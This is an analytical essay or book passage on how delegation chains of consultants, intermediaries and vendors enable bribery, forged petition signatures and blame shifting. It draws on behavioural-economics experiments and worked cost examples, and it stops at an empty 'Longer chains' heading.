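The game in *Intermediaries in Corruption* has four players, who each start with 35 units of play money worth 25 cents a unit. A "private citizen" may offer a bribe to a "public official" through an intermediary. According to the instructions, the intermediary must hand over everything except a commission of 1 unit and cannot refuse. If the bribe is 10 units and the official accepts it, the citizen and the official each end up 5 units ahead. The intermediary gains the commission, and a fourth player, who represents the rest of society and makes no decisions, loses 15 units. Together, the four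 players end up 4 units worse off. Participants played only once and never learned who their partners were, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

Real middlemen are also useful because they know whom to pay and how much. To separate this knowledge from any effect on the conscience, the researchers told citizens in a comparison group the smallest bribe their official would take. Corruption was still higher with a middleman, even though these citizens already had the information one would have brought. In Agencia SINC's *Intermediaries Increase Corruption*, a 2014 news release, Mikhail Drugov admitted that the researchers had not expected such a passive intermediary to have any influence.

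In a questionnaire afterwards, citizens who had paid bribes were more likely to call their own decisions fair if they had paid through a middleman. The players who represented society also judged those who used a middleman less harshly. A middleman made no such difference to how corrupt officials judged their own decisions, so the evidence that a middleman eases an official's conscience comes only from how officials played. In a 2011 draft, Drugov and colleagues had suggested that a middleman might shift responsibility for starting the deal away from the briber. That would fit the questionnaire results fairly well, since the official never starts the deal.

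Lying seems to work much the same way. In *Avoiding lying*, Erat (2013) let people who stood to gain from a lie either tell it themselves or employ an agent. A significant fraction employed the agent, and more did so when the lie would hurt the victim more. Laziness can't explain that increase, because an agent saves the same effort however much the victim loses. Women delegated more often than men, especially when the harm was larger.

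But people might use an agent for other reasons, such as the hope that the agent will be honest. *Lying through others* (Gawn and Innes, 2019) therefore tested a narrower explanation, that people mind a lie less when another person tells it for them. Participants were more willing to lie through a delegate than to lie directly. If this explanation is right, sponsors who knew exactly what their vendors do would still have fewer scruples than if they did the work themselves.

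### The person in the middle

Unlike a sponsor, an intermediary receives the idea from somebody above and passes it to somebody below who will carry it out. The best-known evidence about intermediaries comes from research on obedience. In Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter ordered each participant to punish a "learner" with electric shocks of increasing strength, using a machine with 30 switches. The learner was working with the experimenter and received no shocks. Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to the last switch and 14 stopped earlier.

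Stanley Milgram later tried a version of his obedience experiment in which a second person pressed the shock switches and the participant only helped to run the learning test. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), he reported that 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. Most of them evidently found it easier to assist with the shocks than to give them.

Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann made a more direct comparison in Australia in 1974. Some of their participants were "transmitters", who relayed the order to give a shock, and others were "executants", who carried it out by pressing the switch. Among the transmitters, 54% continued to the highest shock, about twice the 28% of executants who did, even though a transmitter could refuse just as easily. The gap was similar for men (68% of transmitters against 40% of executants) and women (40% against 16%).

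This is worrying for chains with several intermediaries, since nearly everyone in them is a transmitter. The marketing company in the sugar-tax petition sent an email and did not forge anything itself. Kilham and Mann's transmitters relayed an explicit order to hurt someone, while the marketing company relayed a number and a date. It is harder to refuse to pass on something that sounds innocent, so being an intermediary is probably even easier in business than in the experiment.

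People will also misbehave for someone else's benefit without being ordered to. *Lying for others* adapted a well-known experiment in which participants roll a die in private and are paid according to what they report, so that the money sometimes went to another, anonymous participant. People lied less for a stranger than for themselves, but a significant number still lied for the stranger, though they gained nothing. Participants reporting for a stranger either told the truth or claimed the maximum. Intermediaries and vendors also have a fee at stake, so one would expect them to lie more.

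### Obedience, displacement and diffusion

*Responsibility diffusion* is the weakening of each person's sense of responsibility when several people share in an act. It differs from obedience, which is the behaviour of doing something because a person with authority said to. Someone can obey and still feel entirely responsible and wretched about it.

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *displacement of responsibility* for people's view of their own actions as the doing of the authority who called for them. He listed it separately from diffusion of responsibility among the mechanisms that let people suspend their moral standards. In displacement, people assign responsibility to one particular person, usually a superior, whereas in diffusion they spread it thinly over everyone involved, and there need not be a superior. A clerk at the petition vendor who thinks "the manager told me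 to" is displacing responsibility, while one who thinks "I only formatted the spreadsheet" is diffusing it.

Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested diffusion of responsibility in 1975 by having people set the strength of electric shocks as a punishment. Participants chose stronger shocks when a group shared responsibility for the level than when each person was responsible for their own choice.

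Milgram explained obedience as a displacement of responsibility. He thought that people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state", in which a person "feels responsible to the authority directing him" but not for the content of what the authority prescribes (quoted in Blass, 1999, *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*). His own figures support this only in part. After the experiment, he asked participants to divide responsibility for the shocks among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Obedient participants took about 36% of it and defiant ones took 48%, but both groups gave the experimenter the same share, about 38%. The obedient participants assigned the difference to the learner, the man they believed they were shocking. They may have arrived at this division afterwards to make themselves feel better.

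Obedience explains little about a chain in which nobody gives the order, and a client lacks most of what gave Milgram's experimenter power. Blass showed 35 college students part of Milgram's film, in which a man keeps giving shocks, and asked them to rank six explanations for why he went on. The students ranked the experimenter's scientific expertise first, very closely followed by his right to give instructions. Wanting the experimenter's approval came fifth. The students were guessing at another man's motives some thirty years later, so the ranking is weak evidence. Still, an advocacy group that hires a lead generator has money, but no expertise in lead generation and no general right to command anybody.

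Expertise can even lead people to resist authority. One of Milgram's participants stopped at 255 volts and told the experimenter that he was an electrical engineer and knew what shocks did to people. In a delegation chain, the person who knows most about the work is usually the vendor at the bottom. If deference to authority were the main problem, vendors should be the most likely to object.

### Bystanders and links

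In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané ran the classic experiment on responsibility diffusion, which involved no authority or delegation. They put New York students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. During the discussion, a recording played of a student who began to stammer, reported having a seizure and asked for help. Some participants believed nobody else could hear it, while others believed one or four more students were listening, though these too were recordings.

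| Others supposedly listening | Participants | Sought help before the fit ended | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The participants who did nothing were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that the presence of others had made each person feel less obliged to act.

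A victim is not necessarily worse off in a crowd. If five real students had been listening and each had independently had a 31% chance of seeking help, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. With two students at 62% each, it is 1 − 0.38², or about 86%. Both are close to the 85% for a student alone. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three cities and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and that intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present.

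The same arithmetic applies to a long chain only if everyone has the same information and decides independently. Under those conditions, if each of five links had a 31% chance of asking whether the names were real, somebody would ask 84% of the time, and the chain would be fairly safe. Darley and Latané's experiment came close to meeting these conditions, because the bystanders all heard the same cry at the same moment and could not tell what the others were doing.

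The links in a delegation chain act in turn, so when the sponsor signs the contract, there is no forgery yet to notice. By the time the signatures come back up, each intermediary can assume that the one below has checked them, and may have a written assurance saying so. If five links all rely on a single check, they have a 31% chance of catching the problem, rather than the 84% that five independent checks would give. Unlike a bystander, who only fails to act, an intermediary signs, pays and passes things on. That ought to make the intermediary feel more responsible, and perhaps it does, but each of those acts looks harmless by itself.

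Acting first can also be an advantage. *Strategic avoidance of lying costs* (2020) describes a cheating game in which two players move one after the other, and both profit if at least one of them lies. The first player can tell the truth, leave the lie to the second and collect the money without asking for anything. The second player has nobody left to rely on. So diffusion of responsibility is a much better explanation of why sponsors and intermediaries don't ask questions than of why a vendor forges names, because the vendor knows who is doing the forging.

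### When delegation does not make people more selfish

Some experiments provide evidence against this pattern. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let principals divide money themselves or leave the decision to an agent. Principals kept the decision nearly half the time, and when they did, recipients got less and inequality was higher than when an agent decided.

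Much of this seems to come from which principals chose to delegate. The principals who kept the decision also gave less than dictators in the standard game, who have to decide for themselves. People who delegated in more than half the rounds gave significantly more than people who delegated less often, so the stingier principals were keeping the decision for themselves. This makes sense because somebody who is comfortable keeping the money has no use for an agent, who might give some of it away. An agent is more useful to somebody who would like to keep the money but feels bad about it, but only if the agent can be relied on to keep it.

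The agents in Hamman and colleagues' experiment became reliable in that sense because their income depended on being hired. An agent who does not need to please the principal may share as an ordinary person would. This difference could reconcile the two results, although only an experiment that varied the agents' pay and nothing else would settle the question. If this explanation is right, delegation does the most damage when the agent depends on the principal for the next job, as most vendors do.

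Economists have long suspected the opposite problem, that managers with too much freedom will be generous with their employers' money. *Delegated Social Responsibility* (Szymczak, 2026), a working paper from the Halle Institute for Economic Research in Germany, describes an experiment prompted by this suspicion. Agents received a flat wage and chose how hard to work and how much to transfer to, or take from, a third party. Principals set targets and wages but could not enforce them. The principals set ethically constrained targets and paid wages in line with standards of fairness, rather than using the agents as cover for greed.

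On average, however, the agents took money from the third party. More prosocial agents did not give more, but they did earn higher total returns. Szymczak describes their behaviour as loyalty that is sensitive to norms. The terms of the contract also affected what agents did, although nobody could enforce them.

Szymczak's results suggest that a stated limit can have some influence on agents even without a penalty behind it, which is a reason to keep limits intact as they pass down a chain. They also suggest that decent people may treat outsiders badly out of loyalty to whoever hired them. Szymczak's principals behaved better than those of Hamman and colleagues, possibly because they had to state a target. Choosing an agent who happens to share nothing is more comfortable than writing down "share nothing". If that explains the difference, principals should behave better when they have to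 put into words what they want.

In a 2007 study of the dictator game by the economist John List, far fewer players gave anything once the rules also allowed them to take money from the recipient. Results from such games can change a good deal with the choices offered, so one should not read too much into any single average.

### From small games to firms

The dictator game measures generosity towards strangers. A student who keeps $10 has not committed fraud, and companies routinely keep money they could give to strangers without doing anything wrong. The experiments on bribes and lies are closer to the forged comments, but the victims had agreed to take part and lost only a few dollars. In the bribery game, the fourth player lost 15 units, worth $3.75.

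Firms differ from the laboratory in ways that could make misconduct either less or more likely. A company can be sued, its executives can lose their jobs, and its vendors may talk, which should make it more careful than an anonymous student. But the sums are much larger, the victims are usually further away, and the chain may have four or five links where the experiments had two or three. Executives also have a respectable reason to delegate that students in a dictator game lack, which is that someone else is better at the job. Executives who want distance from a task can therefore delegate it without admitting that motive, even to themselves.

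Some evidence suggests that people behave the same way in the laboratory as outside it. Olivier Armantier and Amadou Boly ran a bribery experiment in Burkina Faso both in a laboratory and in a real job where the workers did not know that anyone was studying them. After adjustment for individual characteristics, people were about equally likely to engage in bribery in the two settings. *Predictors of Bribe-Taking*, a later study of who accepts bribes, takes such findings as support for laboratory research on corruption in general. That is reasonable, but Armantier and Boly did not test the effect of a middleman.

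*Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), by Marianne Bertrand, Simeon Djankov and colleagues, is the most telling field study of middlemen. The researchers followed 822 people in Delhi who wanted a driving licence and offered a randomly chosen group a bonus for getting one quickly. The bonus group was more likely to make illegal payments and to get licences without knowing how to drive, though no one had told them to break the law. All the illegal payments went through private agents, not straight to officials. But the applicants may have used agents because agents knew how to get round the driving test, rather than because paying through someone else felt less wrong.

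Companies also give practical reasons for using intermediaries. In Tina Søreide's 2006 survey of Norwegian exporters, half said an intermediary's most important quality was having ties with the relevant decision makers. Such an intermediary could be a salesman with good contacts or someone who passes on bribes.

*Transparent Corruption* tried to separate such motives in Venezuela, where many people pay middlemen called *gestores* to handle bureaucracy for them. It examined whether a gestor's illicit connections affected demand for the service. Higher prices put participants off, which shows they were paying attention, but the main results were inconclusive. The paper suggests that most participants may have assumed all gestores use illicit connections, so being told about them would have changed nothing.

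## How blame shifts and why not knowing pays

Delegation can protect a principal from other people's anger as well as from a bad conscience. *Blame shifting* occurs when delegation moves other people's blame from the principal to the agent. Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others, and some firms now sell this as a service. The McShane Group, which supplies temporary executives to companies in trouble, advertised that such an executive could make the unpopular decisions and move on, leaving the permanent successor "untainted by any residual negative feelings toward his or her predecessor".

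### Who gets punished

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, quote that advertisement and then measure the effect by letting people who lose from a decision punish others for it. Students in Zurich played in groups of four with 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. One player, the dictator, could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair split that gave 9 points each to the dictator and a second player, the delegate, and 1 point each to the two receivers. The dictator could instead hand the decision to the delegate, who could not refuse it. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take up to 7 points in total from the other players, in any combination.

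| What happened | Average points taken from the dictator | Average points taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Dictator delegated, delegate chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Dictator delegated, delegate chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Dictator chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Delegating cut the dictator's punishment for an unfair split by 69%, although the dictator got the same 9 points and could have guaranteed a fair split. Dictators who delegated were still punished, and they lost more than delegates who had merely stood by.

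Only 40% of delegates chose the unfair split, so a dictator who delegated risked ending up with 5 points. Delegating still had the highest expected payoff, at 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24), or about 5.9 points, compared with 4.7 for choosing the unfair split directly and 4.8 for choosing the fair one. Dictators behaved as if they understood this. When receivers could not punish, 17% of dictators delegated, compared with 56% when receivers could. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers continued to spare dictators who delegated.

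Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a formula that defines a player's responsibility as that player's share of the total rise in the probability of the unfair split. Based on the choices people actually made, that probability was 39% before anyone moved, 40% after the dictator delegated, and 100% after the delegate chose it. The dictator therefore contributed 1 of the 61 percentage points, or about 2% of the responsibility. This formula accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of the players' intentions and 21% for a measure of how unequal the result was.

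The same formula would assign heavy blame to a principal who sets impossible terms. Suppose a properly paid vendor forges signatures 5% of the time, and a vendor paid 40 cents a signature does so 90% of the time. A marketing company that offers 40 cents raises the probability of forgery by 85 percentage points, and the vendor's decision to forge adds the remaining 10, so the company bears 89% of the responsibility. But nobody can apportion blame this way without knowing the price and how it affects the likelihood of forgery. The public usually learns who forged the signatures long before it learns what anyone paid, if it ever learns the price.

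### Agents with no real choice

In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman took the fair option away from the delegate. Their dictator could choose a fair split of $20, choose one of two unfair splits, or delegate. The delegate could choose only between the unfair splits, and so decided only which of the two receivers got $2 and which got nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher's formula assigns this delegate no responsibility, because delegation had already made an unfair result certain.

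Receivers punished the delegate even though the delegate could only choose between two unfair splits. They took an average of $0.95 from delegates when the dictator chose an unfair split directly, and $1.72 when the delegate chose it. The dictator's punishment fell from $2.58 to $1.92. In another version, the delegate could only press a button that made a computer pick one of the unfair splits, and receivers then punished the delegate about as much as when the dictator chose directly.

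*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents*, a 2020 preprint, offers an explanation that fits these results quite well. The explanation is that people who carry out a decision directly cause the harm and also plan when, where and how to achieve the goal, so observers see them as mentally involved in the harm. Delegates in Oexl and Grossman's experiment underestimated how much blame they would receive. Vendors may make the same mistake when they accept work that a better-known firm would rather not do.

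Blame can also shrink without shifting to anyone else. In Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), a first player could split $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to split it to an intermediary, who had to pay whatever price the first player set. An onlooker could then reduce the first player's earnings, but nobody else's. The average reduction was $5.22 when the first player kept the $10 and $4.30 when the first player sold the right for $10, even though the poorer player got nothing in either case, since a $10 price left the intermediary nothing to share.

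That is a reduction of 18%, compared with 26% in Oexl and Grossman's main experiment and 69% in Bartling and Fischbacher's. The games differ, so the ranking is only suggestive, but it makes sense that an agent with a real choice gives the best protection from blame. A principal who dictates the method is less protected than one who sets a target and leaves the rest to the vendor. However, using a third party made no significant difference in a variant that Coffman built around taking money instead of keeping it.

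### Harm by companies

*Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) used a story based on a real sale, which is closer to a corporate scandal than laboratory experiments with points and dollars. In 2005 the drug company Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which raised the price. Some patients' monthly costs went from $160 to $1,100.

In one version of the story, a large company raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. In the other, it sold the drug to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. People who read only one version rated the large company's conduct from 1 to 10, where 10 meant very unethical. They gave it 6.85 for raising the price and 5.05 for selling the drug, although patients paid more after the sale. Stories about toxic land and a polluting power station produced similar gaps.

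People who saw both versions together judged the sale to be worse. They could see that $15 was more than $9, and the extra hand-over no longer lessened the blame. Judgments reversed in the same way in the toxic land and power station cases.

A company that sells a drug may not know what price the buyer will set, and that would be a fair reason for leniency. So Paharia and colleagues kept the final price at $9 and varied what the company knew and controlled, which produced four stories. In the study, 518 people each read one story and 43 people read all four.

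| What the large company did | Rating by people who read one story | Rating by people who read all four |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a firm that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold it knowing that the firm would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Hired a firm to sell it at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

The two groups came from different places, so only comparisons within a column mean much. When the company knew what would happen, people who read all four stories blamed it nearly as much for using an intermediary as for acting directly, and the difference was not significant. Those who read a single story were still more lenient towards a company that had hired another firm to charge the exact price it wanted.

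### When blame returns to the principal

People blame a principal more when they can compare the delegated act with the same act done directly, but newspaper readers seldom get that comparison. They read about the vendor that forged the names, without a second article about a sponsor who forged them personally. Someone can supply the comparison by asking what people would think if the principal had done the same thing without delegating it.

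Suspicion about motives also helps. Paharia and colleagues asked some people to consider, before rating the company, whether it had sold the drug to avoid bad publicity. Those people rated the company 5.42, while people who considered the question only afterward rated it 4.40. Both groups thought the motive about equally likely. Apparently most people don't think to ask why a company used somebody else.

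Delegating to a die shifts less blame than delegating to a person. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, receivers took 2.98 points from dictators who delegated to a die that produced an unfair roll. This was less than the 4.64 points they took when the dictator made the unfair choice directly, but more than twice what dictators lost after delegating to a person.

Obvious attempts to shift blame can backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?* (2018), either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced how much money the recipients would get. Recipients punished both more heavily for an unfair decision when the spokesperson announced it and there was room for shifting blame. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision makers tended to give reasons, and recipients seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame. A lawyer's letter full of sympathy for the victims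 might therefore harm a client more than a dry one.

Competition can reduce the blame a buyer gets for a low price. *Competitive Pricing Reduces Wasteful Counterproductive Behaviors* (Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder, 2017) reports an experiment in which a powerful buyer could trade with one of two sellers. Sellers punished low prices significantly less when an auction produced them than when the buyer dictated the same terms. If this carries over to the petition, a marketing company that takes the lowest bid will meet less resentment than one that sets the price at 40 cents itself, though the vendor has just as little money to do the work.

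### Choosing not to know

Since knowledge brings so much of the blame back, a principal has a reason to avoid it. Deliberate ignorance requires at least a suspicion, because nobody can steer clear of a fact without some idea of what it might be. An honestly ignorant principal had no reason for suspicion, or asked sensible questions and believed a convincing lie. A careless principal could easily have found out but never thought of it or never got round to it. (Courts draw related lines under the name of wilful blindness.)

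An honest sponsor, a careless one and a deliberately ignorant one may all say truthfully that they did not know. One way to tell them apart is to offer them the answer without any effort on their part. For example, somebody who has already phoned ten of the people on the sugar-tax petition could offer the sponsor the results. The honest sponsor and the careless one will both want them, though the careless one may be embarrassed. The deliberately ignorant sponsor will find a reason to decline.

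Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, made an offer of this kind in the laboratory. Dictators chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. In the basic game, they knew that the other player would get $1 under A and $5 under B. In that game, 74% of dictators chose B, which cost them $1 and gave the other player $4 more.

Other dictators did not know what the other player would get. A coin toss had decided whether the other player's payments were the same as in the basic game or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both players. The dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half did not. When A was the harmful option, 37% of dictators chose B, half the share in the basic game.

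Some of those who did not click would presumably have taken the $6 however it affected the other player, so knowing would not have changed their choice. But only 26% took the $6 in the basic game. If the two groups were alike, at least half of those who stayed ignorant would have been generous had they known.

The dictators might also have been lazy or impatient, since clicking took a little effort and delayed their pay. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the other player's payments and one that did not. Every dictator had to open one, and both took the same effort. Generous choices fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% of dictators chose not to know. With only 54 participants, half of them dictators, the exact percentages mean little. The experimenters also arranged the payments so that they could not tell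 who had chosen what. Nobody could have blamed these dictators personally, so many of them were probably protecting their opinion of themselves.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others, and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points. With a sample this large, the effect is well established, though it is much smaller than in the first experiment. The two figures also suggest that most people who stay ignorant are not using it as an excuse. If 40% avoid the information and about 16% behave differently as a result, the other 24% would have done much the same anyway. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* tested rival explanations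 and also argues that a wish to avoid looking selfish is not the only motive.

### The deniability argument

These results support an argument that people often make about scandals in delegation chains:

1. People blame a principal less for misconduct that the principal did not know about.
2. The principal can choose whether to know.
3. Looking costs money, and a principal who finds misconduct has a duty to do something about it.
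4. Therefore a self-interested principal does not look.

Paharia and colleagues' results support the claim that blame depends on knowledge, but only for some audiences. People who read all four stories blamed the company much more when it knew about the price rise. Among people who read only one story, the ratings were 6.35 when the company knew and 5.85 when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A principal who faces only the casual public is therefore protected mostly by the intermediary and rather little by ignorance. Ignorance is more useful against people who examine a case closely, such as the New York attorney general, whose conclusion about the broadband companies depended on what the companies knew directly.

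People in business have less choice about what they know than participants in an experiment who can decide whether to press a button and find out. Broadband for America's organisers could hardly avoid the press reports of forged comments, though they could avoid asking whether their own vendors were to blame. People further down the chain have even less choice, and the vendor has none because it always knows where its names came from.

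Looking usually costs little. A Texas legislator checked his suspicious letters by telephone. In Dana and colleagues' experiment, looking was free and half the dictators still declined. Having to act on the answer costs far more, as the petition shows. Say the sponsor thinks there is a 50% chance that 80,000 of its signatures are forged. A check costs $2,000, and replacing the forgeries with real signatures costs $160,000. If the sponsor doesn't look, any forgeries have a 10% chance of coming out and costing it $500,000 in lawyers and lost customers, even though it didn't know about them.

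Not checking has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.1 × $500,000, or $25,000. Checking has an expected cost of $2,000 plus 0.5 × $160,000, or $82,000. A sponsor that cares only about money would not check, even if the check were free. It would check if the chance of exposure rose above about one in three. It would also check if its contract made the consultant pay to replace forged signatures, because the sponsor would then pay only for the check.

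So the conclusion also requires that exposure be unlikely or do little harm to a principal who didn't know. Where either condition holds, the incentive is real, but people don't always act on it. About 60% of the participants in Vu and colleagues' analysis chose to learn how their actions would affect others. In Oexl and Grossman's experiment, dictators who expected delegation to spare them more punishment were not significantly more likely to delegate. Many people evidently want to know, or dislike feeling that they are hiding.

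*No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* tested whether people exploit such excuses when they take bribes and found that they did not. The paper notes that in some settings taking the largest bribe may not count as a serious breach of a norm, so people would not need an excuse. Similarly, in a trade where everyone buys names from doubtful lists, people might not bother to avoid the facts because knowing them would not be embarrassing.

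### What an assurance is worth

A principal who asks no questions looks bad if the misconduct comes out, so it is safer to ask the vendor for an assurance that everything is in order. Ralph Reed's lawyer cited such assurances when BuzzFeed News asked about the net neutrality comments.

A vendor's assurance is evidence of honesty only if an honest vendor is more likely to give it than a dishonest one. Suppose a sponsor thinks there is a 30% chance that its vendor is forging signatures, and the vendor writes that every signature is genuine. An honest vendor would write that, but so would nearly any forger, since refusing would amount to a confession. The sponsor should therefore still put the chance of forgery at about 30%.

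Now suppose the sponsor phones one person listed on the petition, who denies having signed it. Perhaps 5% of the people on an honest vendor's petition would say the same because they had forgotten, while 80% of those on a forger's would. The denial raises the chance of forgery from 30% to (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05), or 87%, so the sponsor learns far more from this one call than from any number of letters from the vendor.

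The letter still gives the sponsor an excuse. It shows that the sponsor asked, which makes deliberate ignorance hard to distinguish from the honest ignorance of someone who asked and believed a lie. It also means the vendor has made a further choice, to lie as well as to forge, and the blame experiments suggest that observers focus on whoever made the last real choice before the harm. Every intermediary can get the same protection by asking the party below it.

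Some people rely on assurances in good faith. Most vendors are honest, and a buyer who checked every statement would have little time for other work. Custom also makes trust easier. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* observes that people find it much easier to maintain a biased belief when all their peers share it. A consultant whose competitors all accept the same standard clause may never wonder what it proves.

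Some assurances are real evidence because a forger would have trouble giving them. A vendor could hand over recordings of the calls in which people agreed to sign, let the sponsor pick fifty names and call them that afternoon, or promise to pay $20 for every false signature. An honest vendor loses little by agreeing to any of these. A vendor with 80,000 forgeries would risk $1.6 million by promising the $20 payments, forty times what it earned from the job.

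## How prices and targets make fraud the likely result

A sponsor who wants a genuine petition, looks into anything odd and pays every bill on time can still receive forged signatures. The incentives in the contracts and the share of the money that reaches the people collecting signatures can be enough to make forgery likely.

### Paying for what can be counted

Economists long had trouble explaining why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay by results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, pointed out that most jobs have several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. A school that pays teachers by test scores gives them a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and good writing. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her classes the answers to the state's tests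 in order to improve her performance rating.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides effort between a part of the job that nobody can measure, t₁, and a part that the principal can measure, t₂. The agent's pay is αx + β, where x is the measured result, α is the rate per unit and β is a fixed sum. The strain of the work is C(t₁ + t₂), so an hour is equally tiring whichever part it goes to. If α is above zero, moving an hour from t₁ to t₂ raises the agent's pay without making the work more tiring, so the agent moves every hour. If α is zero, the agent gains nothing by moving hours and is willing to divide them as the principal asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus. When the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract of this kind pays only a fixed sum.

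Their example is a builder who remodels a house. Delays are common and make homeowners miserable, yet few of these contracts offer a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can tell when the work is late but can't easily judge how carefully it was done, so a bonus for speed would draw the builder's effort away from care. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and the buyer can specify and inspect its quality.

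The sugar-tax petition resembles the house in that the sponsor can count signatures but can't see whether people read the petition and agreed with it. Without their agreement, the signatures are worthless to an honest sponsor, so paying per signature is about the worst arrangement available. In the basic model, the agent neglects the unmeasured work but doesn't lie about the rest. This explains why a canvasser would stop describing the petition to people, but explaining why a vendor would forge their names requires looking at prices.

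### Two dollars at the top, one at the bottom

In the first version of the petition, the job became impossible because one firm took an unusually large cut, but this can also happen when every firm takes an ordinary cut. Suppose the sponsor pays $2.00 a signature and each of the three intermediaries keeps 20% of what it receives. A real signature now costs the vendor $1.50 to collect, and a forged one costs $0.05.

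| | Receives | Keeps | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | $2.00 | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| Advocacy firm | $1.60 | $0.32 | $1.28 |
| Marketing company | $1.28 | $0.26 | $1.02 |

The sponsor and the consultant each offered more than a real signature costs, but the vendor gets only about $102,400 for 100,000 signatures that would cost $150,000 to collect. An honest vendor would lose about $47,600, so it would decline the work, while a forger would spend $5,000 and make a profit of about $97,400.

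Having mostly honest vendors does little to prevent fraud. If 95 out of 100 are honest, a marketing company that offers the job to all of them will get 95 refusals and up to five acceptances, all from forgers. The sponsor hears only that somebody took the job, not that others refused it, so the price seems fair.

The threat of punishment could also deter forgers. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty must be more than $97,400 ÷ 0.05, or about $1.95 million, for the expected penalty to exceed the $97,400 gain. That is 19 times the vendor's fee. A small vendor with $200,000 in assets can't lose more than that, however large the fine, so the chance of catching it would have to be about 49%. Checking the signatures is one way to raise that chance.

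The sponsor could instead raise its price to $2.93, which would leave $1.50 for the vendor after three cuts of 20%. Or it could remove two of the intermediaries, so that the consultant hired the vendor directly at $1.60. Either change makes an honest job possible, but forgery would still be more profitable. At $1.60, an honest vendor earns $10,000 and a forger earns $155,000. A vendor who cares only about money now gains $145,000 by forging, and the penalty needed to deter it rises to $2.9 million. The higher price helps by letting vendors who would rather be honest take the job.

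A low price doesn't prove fraud. A vendor that collects for three petitions at the same stall might need only 80 cents for each signature and could do the job honestly for $1.02. Similarly, the broadband industry spent about 49 cents on each fake comment, but the job was impossible to do honestly at that price only if a real comment would have cost more.

### When rivals cheat

The honest vendor in the example can refuse the petition and wait for better work, but that is harder if all the other work is priced the same way. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) argued that people often blame greed for misconduct that competition spreads.

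Competition can push a manufacturer to employ children without making the manufacturer greedier. A hypothetical shoe manufacturer employs only adults, makes a pair for $8 and sells it for $10. Rivals then hire children, make a pair for $7 and drive the price down to $7.50. The manufacturer now loses 50 cents on every pair and must hire children or close. In less extreme cases, the manufacturer still makes a profit, but a smaller one. Shleifer treats ethical conduct as something people buy more of when their income is higher, so a manufacturer who earns less will give up less money for the sake of principle.

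Nike can afford to listen to protests about child labour because its name lets it charge more than its shoes cost to make. Shleifer thought that a subcontractor in a poor country who refused to hire children, and counted on consumers to reward this, "surely cannot survive". If that is right, the vendor that does the work in a delegation chain tends to have almost no money to spare for scruples, unlike the well-known company at the top.

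Shleifer also explained why some kinds of corruption spread more easily than others. A bribe that reduces a company's taxes saves the company money and enriches the official, so neither will report it. If an official demands a bribe for a permit the company should get anyway, the company has a reason to complain. Forged signatures are more like the tax bribe, since the vendor makes money and its customer gets the number of signatures it wants.

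In his article, Shleifer argues from examples and doesn't test the claim. Basu, in *When Competition Corrupts*, reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which corrupt firms have lower costs and drive honest ones out once the market is competitive enough. The Dish's *Competition And Corruption* (2012) describes field research on businesses that cheat on vehicle emissions tests, which found more misconduct where they faced a greater threat of losing customers to rivals. But drivers usually want their cars to pass, so a strict tester directly displeases the customer. The finding therefore applies better to intermediaries who want numbers and don't mind how they get them than to a sponsor who would be horrified by forgeries.

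Shleifer was optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and people will pay more for ethical conduct as they get richer. This may well be true of countries over decades, but it doesn't remove the pressure on a vendor to win this month's contract.

### Longer chains

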